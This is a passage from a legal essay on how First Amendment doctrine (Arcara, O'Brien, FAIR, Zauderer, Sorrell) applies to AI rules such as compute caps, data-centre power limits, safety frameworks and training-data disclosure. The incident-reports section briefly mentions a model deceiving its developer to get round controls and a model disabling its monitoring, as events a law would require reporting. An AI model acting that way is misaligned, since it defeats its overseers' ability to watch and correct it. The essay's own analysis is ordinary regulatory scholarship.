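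The Seventh Circuit extended the idea to technology in *American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois v. Alvarez* (2012). Illinois had made it a felony to record almost any conversation, even in public, without everyone's consent. The ACLU wanted to openly record Chicago police officers at work and publish the recordings, but its staff risked up to 15 years in prison. Cook County's top prosecutor argued that the First Amendment does not protect recording at all.

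Judge Diane Sykes disagreed. She wrote that if recording had no protection, a state could suppress speech by restricting "an early step in the speech process". For example, a ban on taking notes at a public meeting would affect what people could report about it. She borrowed another example from the legal scholar Robert Post. A law against using film projectors without a licence would raise a First Amendment question because projectors are essential to cinema, even though a projector isn't speech.

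Sykes distinguished *Arcara* by what triggered the penalty, which was prostitution in Kenmore and the use of a device for communication in Illinois. She thought intermediate scrutiny was probably the right test, and that the law would very likely fail it because police officers speaking audibly in public have little privacy to protect. The vote was two to one, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Judge Richard Posner dissented, partly out of concern for the law of privacy.

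The legal scholar Ashutosh Bhagwat has studied this problem in laws that restrict making material people intend to publish, including rules on tattoo parlours and bans on making records of farm operations. He argues that the First Amendment must protect the production of speech, since protecting communication would otherwise mean little. But production can cause harm that publication does not, so he thinks it should probably get less protection than communication.

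The economist Bryan Caplan does not make these distinctions in *LLMs and SCOTUS*. He argues that AI output is speech and that the government therefore has no more right to regulate AI than to regulate the New York Times. But antitrust and labour laws do apply to newspapers, as O'Connor pointed out in *Minneapolis Star*. A reader of Caplan's post replied that only the output is speech and that training and safety testing are conduct. That argument is also too simple, because the Court struck down the tax on ink even though ink isn't speech.

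A better way to apply these cases is to ask how closely an input is tied to expression. Newspapers are among the main users of newsprint, so a tax on large quantities of it will fall mostly on them. Electricity runs refrigerators and hospitals as well as printing presses, and no newspaper could claim a constitutional right to an unlimited supply. Computer chips fall somewhere between, because the same kinds of chip can be used for expression and for other work. Scientific American contrasts an AI artwork at New York's Museum of Modern Art with the calculations that steer a driverless car, which express nothing.

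Training is also further from speech than recording is. A microphone captures the sounds that someone will broadcast, whereas a training run produces weights, which produce text only when someone uses the model. Training is more like building a printing press than setting type. But this comparison gives the state only limited help, because a law against large printing presses would certainly face First Amendment review.

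### A power limit for every data centre

Suppose a state forbids any data centre to draw more than 15 megawatts. If each processor uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, one site can run 10,000 at a time. A training run that takes 58 days on 20,000 processors would take 116 days there. A court would ask whether the state had a good enough reason for the delay if it applied *O'Brien*, but probably not if it applied *Arcara*.

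*Arcara* seems the better fit because drawing electricity expresses nothing, and the limit would apply equally to a bank's payment system and a hospital's records. A developer could answer that data centres exist to store and move information, so limiting them is like taxing ink. This argument has some merit, since news sites and film libraries run in data centres. But payroll and stock control systems do too, and *Leathers* shows that a rule can cover speakers along with many other businesses. The state could strengthen its case by applying the same limit to steel mills and aluminium smelters.

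States are already making rules of this general kind. California's governor signed seven data-centre bills in September 2026. They require operators to disclose their water use and pay for grid upgrades, and they subject operators to additional environmental review (Maxwell, *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*, 2026). The purpose is to make the industry cover its own costs, according to LAist's *Newsom clamps down on California data centers as voters turn against the industry* (2026). Oklahoma has a similar law, meant to keep households and small businesses from paying for infrastructure that large electricity users need (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Lawmakers Mark Signing of Landmark Data Center Protections*, 2026). A developer would be very unlikely to defeat a charge for grid upgrades by arguing that it would otherwise have spent the money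 on developing a chatbot.

O'Connor's warning about pretext is more relevant to local decisions. Maxwell reports that communities across California are moving to ban or pause new data centres. Under *Arcara*, a council can safely refuse a permit because of noise or water use, but the First Amendment applies if it refuses because councillors dislike the political answers that the tenant's chatbot gives. Many residents may dislike AI itself, perhaps because they fear for their jobs. That isn't an objection to anyone's message, so it shouldn't count as a motive to suppress speech, although a developer would surely quote the angrier speeches as evidence of one.

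The power limit is therefore the easiest of these rules to defend in court but also the least precise, because the state would have to slow banks and hospitals too in order to slow a few AI developers. O'Connor's reasoning about taxes explains why the law would favour such a clumsy rule. Hospitals will complain to a legislature that burdens them, and their complaints protect everyone else who needs electricity, including speakers.

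### A cap on AI training

A state could cap computing power only for AI training. For example, it could bar anyone from using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, but let a weather service use any number to simulate storms. The cap would cover models that drive cars and design proteins as well as chatbots, so its text wouldn't single out speakers.

In practice it might, because all three models that Epoch AI counted above that line in May 2026 write text. A developer would argue that the cap's "inevitable effect" is to burden companies whose products people use to write and read, just as the tax on large quantities of ink fell on newspapers.

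The state's best answer is that it has a reason to treat AI training differently. Minnesota wanted revenue, which it could have raised from anyone, but a state that fears AI systems escaping human control gains nothing by limiting the computing power used for storm simulations. If the state's evidence is good, this risk should count as the kind of special characteristic that justified singling out TikTok. A court would then have a reason to apply intermediate rather than strict scrutiny, but not a reason to skip First Amendment review.

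The cap would also affect very few companies, which was the other problem with Minnesota's tax. The cap is easier to defend on this point, because the amount of compute is a rough measure of danger, while the amount of ink a newspaper bought had nothing to do with any harm. A revenue condition like the one in SB 53 would be harder to justify, because a start-up with rich investors and no revenue could then train a model that an established company could not, even though the model would be just as dangerous. Minnesota defended its exemption partly by arguing that large publishers could better bear the tax, and the Court was not persuaded.

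Defenders of a cap could also point to the causal steps that the Supreme Court mentioned in the TikTok case. TikTok's users were about to lose an app they already had, while a cap on training would block answers from a model that doesn't exist yet, and only if someone would have built it and people would have used it. But the Seventh Circuit ruled for the ACLU even though the group had not yet made its recordings when it sued. The Seventh Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in Illinois, which has its own frontier AI law, so developers suing there would start with a helpful precedent.

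It is hard to predict whether a court would hold that the First Amendment applies to such a cap. The Supreme Court might well assume again that it does and go straight to intermediate scrutiny. A careful legislature would therefore prepare the evidence needed under *O'Brien* and *Turner* rather than rely on *Arcara*.

### A cap on language models alone

If the state rewrote its cap to cover only models that produce human language, the rule would affect nearly the same companies but would be much harder to defend. A court would no longer have to work out who bears the burden, because the statute would define the covered models by their capacity to produce words. The rule would begin to look like a law on equipment used for speech, such as film projectors.

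A cap on computing power that covered only some models wouldn't automatically be content-based. It would treat a model that writes sermons the same as one that writes recipes, and *Leathers* shows that a state may sometimes treat one medium differently from another. But under *Minneapolis Star*, special treatment without a good explanation suggests that the government's real goal is to suppress expression. Whether the cap was constitutional would therefore depend heavily on the state's reasons for exempting other models.

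The state could say that language models write software and operate computers, which makes them more dangerous than models that produce pictures. This is a reasonable argument, but the developer would ask why the state had ignored protein-design models, which might help someone make a toxin. If the state instead said that language models mislead voters or give people bad ideas, it would be objecting to what readers learn from the text, and strict scrutiny would probably follow. Exempting models that only teach school subjects would create a similar problem, because the cap would depend on what a model writes about.

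A legislature would gain little by drafting its cap this way, because today a cap on all AI training would cover almost the same models.

### Montana's right to compute

Montana protects computing more than the First Amendment clearly does. In April 2025 it became the first state to enact a "right to compute", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), government restrictions on people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest, which is the language of strict scrutiny. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and networks, and the restrictions include permits and tests as well as bans.

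The Act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It then lists four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
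- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances caused by data centres.

The Act also requires anyone who lets certain AI systems control critical infrastructure to develop a risk management policy. The bill's earlier title, which still appears in Montana Free Press's *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), refers to shutdowns of such infrastructure, but the legislature required only the policy.

A Montana county that wanted to limit data centres' electricity would probably face no First Amendment review under *Arcara*, but under the Act it might have to satisfy something like strict scrutiny. If the problem was noise, the county could rely on the nuisance example. Higher electricity bills for the neighbours are not a traditional nuisance, so the county would have to persuade a court that keeping bills down is an interest of the highest order. Laws like California's and Oklahoma's might therefore be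 harder to defend in Montana.

How much harder depends on how a court reads the operative section, which is awkwardly worded. It covers restrictions on computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could read those words as a description of every restriction on computing, which would make the Act very broad. It could also read them as a condition, so that a challenger must first show that the restriction infringes one of those rights. The county could then argue that its power limit infringes neither, and the Act would add much less. The legislature wrote in its findings that "any restrictions" on lawful computing must pass the test, which supports the broader reading.

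The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* praises Montana for filling "a glaring gap" in the law. The gap exists because the First Amendment doesn't clearly protect the use of computers for purposes unrelated to expression. But Montana's Act offers only weak protection because it is an ordinary statute, which the legislature can repeal or override with a later law that makes an exception. The Act also binds only state and local government and expressly leaves federal law unchanged, so it would not stop Congress from capping training runs in Montana.

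The Act also does not change what the First Amendment means. It rests on the property and free-expression clauses of Montana's constitution, and courts there could eventually hold that those clauses protect computing whether or not the statute survives. Such a ruling would give developers lasting protection, as the New York ruling gave the bookshop, but only against Montana's governments. A developer challenging a federal cap would still have to show that the cap burdens expression, and a state's decision to protect computers would not show that.

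## Duties to test, secure and report under Rumsfeld v. FAIR

Most AI safety rules require developers to take particular steps, such as guarding their weights or testing their models, rather than limiting computing power. They often also require developers to write about what they did. The Supreme Court decision that most helps governments defend such duties is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court let Congress make law schools host military recruiters and even send e-mails for them. The decision is much less useful when a law mainly requires developers to produce a document.

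### Military recruiters at law schools

In the 1990s, most American law schools refused to help employers who discriminated against gay applicants, and the armed forces discharged people who were openly gay. Some schools therefore restricted military recruiters. Congress responded with the Solomon Amendment, under which a whole university could lose federal funds if any part of it gave military recruiters worse access to students than it gave other employers. The Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights (FAIR), an association of law schools and faculties, sued. An appeals court sided with FAIR, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the government.

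Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the law regulated conduct because it affected what schools had to do, not what they could say. A school could still put up signs condemning the military's policy or help students organise a protest.

FAIR answered that the schools did have to speak, since a school that e-mailed students about other employers' visits had to do the same for the Army. Roberts accepted that such an e-mail is speech, even if it says only that a recruiter will be in Room 123 at 11 a.m., and that the First Amendment applies to compelled statements of fact as well as opinion. But he held that this speech was "plainly incidental" to the rule on access. In the same way, a ban on racial discrimination in hiring requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only", but is still treated as a law about hiring. Roberts relied on *Giboney*, so the e-mails fit the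 unlawful-conduct route that the Court later described in *Chiles*.

FAIR also argued that turning recruiters away was itself expressive. Roberts replied that someone who sees a recruiter interviewing students off campus can't tell whether the school disapproves of the military, has run out of rooms, or had nothing to do with the choice. The school has to explain its reason, so the message comes from the explanation rather than the act itself. If adding an explanation were enough to make conduct expressive, anyone could turn conduct into speech by talking about it. A person could, for example, refuse to pay income tax and announce that this is a protest against the tax authorities.

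The Court held in the alternative that even if excluding recruiters were expressive, the law would pass the *O'Brien* test, because recruiting serves a substantial interest and works better with equal access. The appeals court had suggested that the military could advertise on television instead, but Roberts left that choice to Congress. A state defending an AI law can probably expect somewhat less deference, because *FAIR* involved Congress's constitutional power to raise armies, and in *McCullen* the Court later required Massachusetts to show that it had seriously considered milder measures.

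### A parade, a newspaper and a recruiting visit

The law schools' best precedents were two unanimous decisions that protected speakers from having to carry someone else's message. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), a Florida statute gave any candidate attacked by a newspaper the right to a free reply of equal prominence. Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the state legislature, demanded one. The Court struck the statute down because a reply takes up space the editors could have used for something else, some editors would avoid controversy so they wouldn't have to print replies, and choosing what to print is the editors' job.

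In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), Massachusetts courts had ordered the private organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade to admit a group that wanted to march under its own banner. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that every unit in a parade contributes to the parade's message, so the order changed what the organisers themselves were saying.

Roberts distinguished both cases on that ground. A school arranges interviews to help its students find jobs, and a recruiter's visit doesn't interfere with anything the school is trying to say. Students can also tell the difference between speech a school endorses and speech the law requires it to permit.

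*FAIR* is therefore a poor precedent for rules about an AI model's answers. If those answers are protected speech, a rule that requires a chatbot to include each party's reply whenever it criticises a politician looks like Florida's statute. *FAIR* is better suited to rules about what happens in the building where the developer keeps the model.

### Locks, tests and visiting evaluators

A duty to secure weights is the clearest case. A developer might say it leaves its weights poorly guarded because it believes in open science, but an outsider who learned of the weak security would more likely attribute it to carelessness or cost. The developer would have to explain its reasons, and *FAIR* protects that explanation but not the weak security itself.

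Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities may involve writing thousands of questions about viruses or computer networks and reading the replies. But the purpose is to find out how a machine behaves, so a duty to run these tests resembles a duty to crash-test cars. The developer remains free to say that the tests are pointless.

A legislature could lose this advantage by choosing which models to test based on the content of their output. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit reviewed a California law that forbade employers to punish workers for skipping certain meetings. California argued that the First Amendment didn't apply because the law regulated how employers treat workers. But the law covered a meeting only if its purpose was to communicate the employer's opinion on religion or politics. Judge Tallman (2026), in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, held that the law inevitably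 singled out employers for their expression, and applied strict scrutiny. A duty to test only chatbots that discuss elections would have the same problem, which a legislature could avoid by requiring tests of every frontier model.

A duty to let outside evaluators query an unreleased model is the AI rule most like the Solomon Amendment. The developer has to give the evaluators access, and they form their own views. If they then publish a harsh report, readers will know that the developer didn't write it, and the developer can respond. The developer might have other objections, based on trade secrets or the law of searches, but its compelled-speech objection is weak. That objection becomes stronger if the developer must print the evaluators' findings in its own launch announcement, which is close to what Florida required of the Miami Herald.

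### Logs and incident reports

A duty to keep logs starts to regulate statements as well as acts. A developer might have to record when it ran each test, which version of the model it used and who opened the weights file. These entries are words, but officials could hardly enforce a duty to test without them, just as they could hardly enforce limits on opioids if pharmacists kept no count. The entries are also as plainly factual as *FAIR*'s example of an e-mail telling students that an Army recruiter will be in Room 123, so *FAIR* should cover them. It would less clearly cover a required explanation of why the developer thought its model was safe enough to release.

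Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the First Amendment can apply to an incident report even if it goes to an agency rather than the public. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses that children were likely to use to write a report on each new service, identifying the risks to children, including exposure to harmful content. The businesses also had to plan how to reduce those risks. The Attorney General could demand a copy of the report but had to keep it confidential. The court held that confidentiality did not matter because the state was still making businesses create an opinion they might not want to express. It distinguished *FAIR* because the provision's primary effect was to compel speech, then applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement.

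AI regulators will want to quote the same opinion's statement that a duty to measure certain risks from a service and report them to the government might raise no First Amendment problem. California's mistake was to require reports on the risk that children would see speech the state disliked, which in effect made each business a censor. The risk that someone will steal a model or use it to attack a power station is of a different kind. The risk that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent falls between the two, because that harm depends on what someone reads.

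Incident reports are legally safer than risk reports because they describe events that have already happened. Under SB 53, a report must include the date, a short plain description and the reasons the incident qualifies as critical. A report that someone copied a developer's weights on 3 May states a fact. But the Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and deciding whether an incident shows that requires judgement. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring a report whenever a model disables its monitoring and letting the agency decide how much that matters.

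### The rules for compelled statements

Once a duty to speak is more than incidental, a state usually tries to show that the speech is commercial. The basic test comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). To save energy, New York had banned electric utilities from running advertisements that promoted the use of electricity. The Supreme Court held that a state may restrict truthful advertising of a lawful product only if the restriction directly advances a substantial state interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Saving energy was a substantial interest, but New York lost because its ban covered even advertisements for energy-saving devices.

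*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) created the more lenient test. Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but he did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court allowed Ohio to discipline him for the omission. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because it gives customers useful information, so an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding a relevant and uncontroversial fact about his own service.

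The Court showed the limits of that reasoning in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), by five votes to four. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion is a controversial subject. The notice was also not incidental to medical practice, as informed consent is, because a clinic had to display it whether or not anyone was having a procedure. But the majority said it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings or uncontroversial factual disclosures about commercial products.

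Lower courts have since disagreed about what makes a fact controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a 2019 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the warning didn't make shops take sides in a political fight. Later Ninth Circuit panels struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk. Under the later approach, a state that made developers warn that their models may help terrorists would risk having the law struck down, because experts disagree about that too.

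A state can also lose in court over a reporting law that doesn't dictate any wording. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned AB 587, which required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General on how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The district court had refused to block the law (Shubb 2023). The Ninth Circuit reversed and applied strict scrutiny, because a company that must say whether and how it defines racism is giving a view on a contested question rather than describing a sale. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the panel distinguished this from requiring a company to disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies, which it suggested a state could do.

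### Where a fact becomes an opinion

If a model correctly answers 62 of 100 test questions about growing a pathogen, that score is a fact. A developer who adds that the model would give a beginner meaningful help is drawing an inference that careful biologists could dispute. If the developer concludes that the risk is acceptable, it is also making a value judgement about how much danger the public should bear.

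The Seventh Circuit made a similar distinction in *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), when it struck down an Illinois law that required an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games. Whether a game is sexually explicit under the state's definition is far more a matter of opinion than whether a product contains a particular chemical. Developers challenging Illinois's frontier AI law could rely on that decision.

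The most useful recent example is about greenhouse gases. On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California laws on climate disclosure. It ruled only on which claims were likely to succeed, so the case continues. The laws contained three duties, and the court treated them differently:

- large companies must report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, which is probably constitutional;
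- they must also report emissions by suppliers, customers and others in their value chain, which is probably not;
- they must publish a report on how climate change threatens their business, which is probably not.

The Ninth Circuit treated the duty to report a company's own emissions as a regulation of commercial speech and allowed it to proceed. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority compared these figures to "product warnings in capital markets" because high emissions may warn investors of lower returns. The court applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the *Zauderer* test was available. It credited studies finding that mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

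The risk reports faced strict scrutiny instead. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should affect their plans. The court regarded these as subjective judgements on a politically contested topic. It also held that California had milder options, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly.

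A frontier AI law requires developers to report on their own operations, such as who can open the weights file, and to make forecasts, such as estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

### xAI and California's training-data law

The first court test of an AI disclosure law concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in the state to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics the summary must cover and much of the court's order. The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether any of the data is under copyright or contains personal information, when the developer collected it, and how the datasets further the system's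 purpose.

The law took effect on January 1, 2026, but covers models released since the start of 2022. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that the law doesn't say how detailed a summary must be and has no enforcement section of its own, so the Attorney General would probably have to use California's general unfair competition law. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries, though OpenAI's was especially general.

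xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on December 29, 2025. It made three constitutional claims:

- under the First Amendment, that the law compels speech;
- under the Fifth, that the law takes the company's trade secrets without compensation;
- under the Fourteenth, that the law is too vague to follow.

xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement against it during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court for the Central District of California denied the request on March 4, 2026.

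Bernal first considered whether the required speech was commercial. Ninth Circuit precedent treats information about an actual or potential transaction as commercial speech, so a summary of training data can qualify even though it does not propose a sale. People can use the summaries to choose between AI models. He gave the example of a buyer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it for medical questions.

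xAI argued that California was really trying to change what models say by exposing data it considered biased. If the company had proved this, the law would have looked much more like the one in *X Corp.* But Bernal found that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or from the statute. He accepted that some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they thought politically slanted, but considered that a legitimate use of product information.

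He then applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, the other commercial speech test. He was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used that test outside misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, he found it implausible that no customer could learn anything useful from a summary. Evidence might still show that the summaries do little for customers or that the law requires more than it needs to. xAI therefore had "a distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than the likelihood a preliminary injunction requires.

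The other claims also failed at this stage. The phrase "high-level summary" may be vague, but the law follows it with a list of topics, and xAI seemed to understand the word "dataset" in its own complaint. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the company had not identified its trade secrets specifically enough. The trade secret claim may also get harder to prove if California accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, because companies could then comply without revealing any secrets.

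xAI appealed, and by mid-May it had asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the ruling, which it called "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California answered in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", in a brief that MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which often litigates for free speech, took the state's side. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed standard whenever a law helps accurate information about a product reach the public. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

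The climate ruling came nine days before that hearing and probably helps California more than xAI. Most of the twelve topics concern what the developer itself collected and did, so disclosing them resembles a company reporting its own emissions. xAI's best reply is that some topics depend on information from other people. A developer who copied billions of web pages may not know who owns them or which are under copyright, just as a manufacturer may not know its suppliers' emissions. But the developer chose to copy the pages and train on them, whereas the manufacturer doesn't run its suppliers' factories.

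xAI also asked the courts to confine *Zauderer* to the prevention of deception, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that either limit would endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and many ordinary rules on finance, health and safety. Even so, the climate ruling suggests that a state can sometimes win without *Zauderer*.

### Whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act can rely on FAIR

California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Because developers must follow what they publish, California's lawyers could argue that the publication duty falls within *FAIR*. On this argument, the state regulates how developers manage dangerous models, and the framework tells the public which practices the developer must follow, much as the e-mail in *FAIR* told students where to find the recruiter. The state doesn't write the framework, and developers remain free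 to criticize SB 53, even alongside it.

Federal food safety law is also a respectable precedent. It requires many manufacturers to write a plan identifying hazards and how they will control them, and few people would call that compelled speech.

The developer answers that in *FAIR* the duty came before the speech, since a law school had to admit recruiters on equal terms even if it never e-mailed anyone. Under SB 53 the speech comes first, because the developer acquires its security and testing duties by writing them into its framework. Without that document, there would be hardly any conduct for the speech to be incidental to. The food manufacturer, by contrast, may not sell contaminated food whatever it writes in its plan, and it shows the plan to inspectors rather than the public.

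The developer's answer seems better, at least for the duty to publish. It fits *NetChoice v. Bonta*, where the rule's primary effect was to compel speech, and *NIFLA*, where the notice was not tied to any procedure. A court might still accept *FAIR* as a defence of the duty to follow the framework, since a developer that fails to take a security measure it promised breaks the law by its conduct.

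A legislature could repair the weakness by regulating more strictly. It could first require developers to take reasonable care to secure their weights and control dangerous capabilities, and then require a written plan and records to show an agency that they had done so. The plan and records would then depend on a duty that exists without them. This result is odd, because politicians often choose transparency as the gentler option, but it resembles the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the climate case, where the court counted direct limits on emissions as less restrictive of speech than risk reports.

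If *FAIR* doesn't apply, the states have to defend the documents as commercial speech, and the outcome may differ by part. A description of existing security practices resembles the terms of service that the court in *X Corp.* said a state might require. The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are harder to defend, because they contain forecasts on a subject that divides politicians. The states can answer that a developer is assessing its own product, often from its own tests, while the companies in the climate case had to guess about future legislation and public opinion. They can add that the risks here are deaths and wrecked infrastructure, whereas those in *NetChoice* involved disfavoured ideas.

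The commercial link is weaker for SB 53 than for AB 2013. Someone choosing a chatbot may care what data it learned from, but most of the people a biological weapon would kill are not the AI developer's customers. California could reply that investors care, since a company whose model caused a catastrophe might not survive the lawsuits, and the climate ruling rested on investors' interests. But California would have more trouble producing evidence comparable to the emissions studies, because developers have published frameworks under SB 53 only since January 2026 and nobody can yet measure whether the frameworks prevent accidents.

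New York may find the RAISE Act easier to defend. Its federal courts follow the Second Circuit, which in 2009 applied *Zauderer* and let New York City require chain restaurants to post calorie counts, even though the menus were not deceptive. A calorie count is a much simpler fact than a catastrophic-risk assessment, so the Act's risk summaries could still fail. But courts would at least start with the more lenient *Zauderer* test for the parts that describe what a developer does.

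## Sorrell v. IMS Health and the protection of information

A state could also regulate the information that goes into a model. It might forbid developers to train on certain virology papers, or stop a company from selling its dataset to developers. Defenders of such a rule would probably argue that data are a raw material, like steel, and that buying or using them is conduct. Vermont made this argument about pharmacy records in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), and the Supreme Court ruled against the state, six to three.

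### Pharmacy records and beef jerky

Drug companies send sales representatives, known as detailers, to doctors' offices to promote brand-name drugs. A detailer sells more if she knows what each doctor already prescribes. Pharmacies record this, and many sell the records to firms such as IMS Health, which group the prescriptions by doctor and lease the results to drug companies. According to the First Circuit's opinion in *IMS Health, Inc. v. Ayotte* (2008), IMS and one other firm processed several billion prescriptions a year, drug companies spent about $4 billion on detailing in 2000, and the average primary care doctor dealt with at least 28 detailers a week.

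Vermont restricted this trade in 2007. Unless the doctor consented:

- pharmacies, insurers and similar businesses could not sell records that identified the doctor;
- they could not let anyone use those records to market drugs;
- drug companies could not use the records for marketing.

Researchers, journalists, insurers and the state could still use the records. The same Act funded a programme to teach doctors about cheaper drugs. The legislature wrote in its findings that the goals of drug marketing were "often in conflict with the goals of the state" and that brand-name companies' spending made the debate over medicines one-sided.

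Vermont had reason to expect to win, because the First Circuit had upheld a similar New Hampshire law. Judge Bruce Selya reasoned that New Hampshire was regulating conduct, since the data firms could still gather and analyse the records and sell them to anyone who wouldn't use them for detailing. He wrote that information had become a commodity, and that the firms were asking for constitutional protection only because they sold it "instead of, say, beef jerky". He cited *FAIR* and applied rational-basis review. He added that even if the law restricted speech, it would pass the *Central Hudson* test as a way to contain drug costs.

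Selya considered only the data firms' rights, because no drug company, detailer or doctor had joined the suit. In Vermont, an association of drug manufacturers also sued. The Second Circuit struck down Vermont's law, which the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc.* (2011) calls "functionally identical" to the ones the First Circuit had upheld. The Supreme Court took the case to settle the disagreement.

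### What the Court decided and what it assumed

Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion rests mainly on the finding that Vermont's law was content-based and speaker-based. An academic group could apparently use the records to persuade doctors to prescribe generic drugs, but a detailer could not use them to recommend a brand-name drug. The legislature's findings showed that it wanted this result, so Kennedy concluded that in practice the law discriminated by viewpoint.

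Lawyers more often quote Kennedy's statement that the Court had already held that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". He cited cases about an intercepted phone call, beer labels and a credit report. He was more cautious about the pharmacy records themselves, saying only that there was "a strong argument" that they were speech. Vermont had asked for an exception to the rule that information is speech, but he saw no need to rule on one, because the law would fail even if the records were a mere commodity. He compared Vermont's law to one that forbids trade magazines to buy or use ink. The Court therefore did not need the rule about information to decide the case.

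The commercial nature of the speech did not help Vermont either. Kennedy did not choose between strict scrutiny and the milder test for commercial speech, because the law failed both. The law did little for doctors' privacy, since pharmacies could share the records with almost anyone except marketers. It might have lowered drug costs, but only by making detailers less persuasive, and a state may not burden truthful speech for fear that listeners will make bad decisions. Vermont never claimed that detailing was false or misleading, although the First Circuit had mentioned a study in which 11% of detailers' statements to doctors were inaccurate.

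Vermont also argued that any effect on speech was a side effect of ordinary commercial regulation. Kennedy agreed that the First Amendment usually allows such side effects. His examples were the "White Applicants Only" sign from *FAIR*, which is part of illegal hiring, and a flag burnt in breach of a ban on outdoor fires. The Supreme Court took its outdoor-fire example in *Chiles* from this passage. Vermont's law was different because promoting brand-name drugs was legal, and the law restricted the records mainly when someone wanted to use them to promote drugs.

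Under *Sorrell*, therefore, a state can't defend a limit on information as a regulation of conduct merely by showing that companies trade in that information. If the state also singles out certain buyers or uses because of what those buyers will say, the burden on speech isn't incidental, even if the thing withheld, like ink, expresses nothing itself.

### Breyer's defence of ordinary regulation

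Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Kagan, thought the majority had mistaken routine business regulation for censorship. Vermont had only withheld data that would have helped detailers tailor their sales pitches, without forbidding anyone to say anything, and pharmacies had those data only because the government made them keep records. Breyer would have given significant weight to the state's legitimate aims and asked whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to them. He thought the law would pass even the *Central Hudson* test.

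Breyer also argued that regulators can hardly avoid singling out subjects and speakers. The Food and Drug Administration controls what companies write on drug labels, but not on furniture labels. The law can bar a car dealer from using credit scores obtained for customers' loan applications to look for new customers. If judges applied heightened scrutiny to all such rules, Breyer warned, they would return to the era of *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours.

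Kennedy had suggested that Vermont would have been in a stronger position if it had banned nearly all sales of the records, as federal medical privacy law does with patients' data. Breyer replied, correctly, that this would restrict even more information. But there is still a good reason to prefer the broader ban, the same one Justice O'Connor gave for preferring general taxes to a tax on newspapers. A legislature that has to inconvenience researchers and insurers as well as detailers is less likely to pass a law just to weaken one side of an argument.

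### Privacy laws and the lower courts

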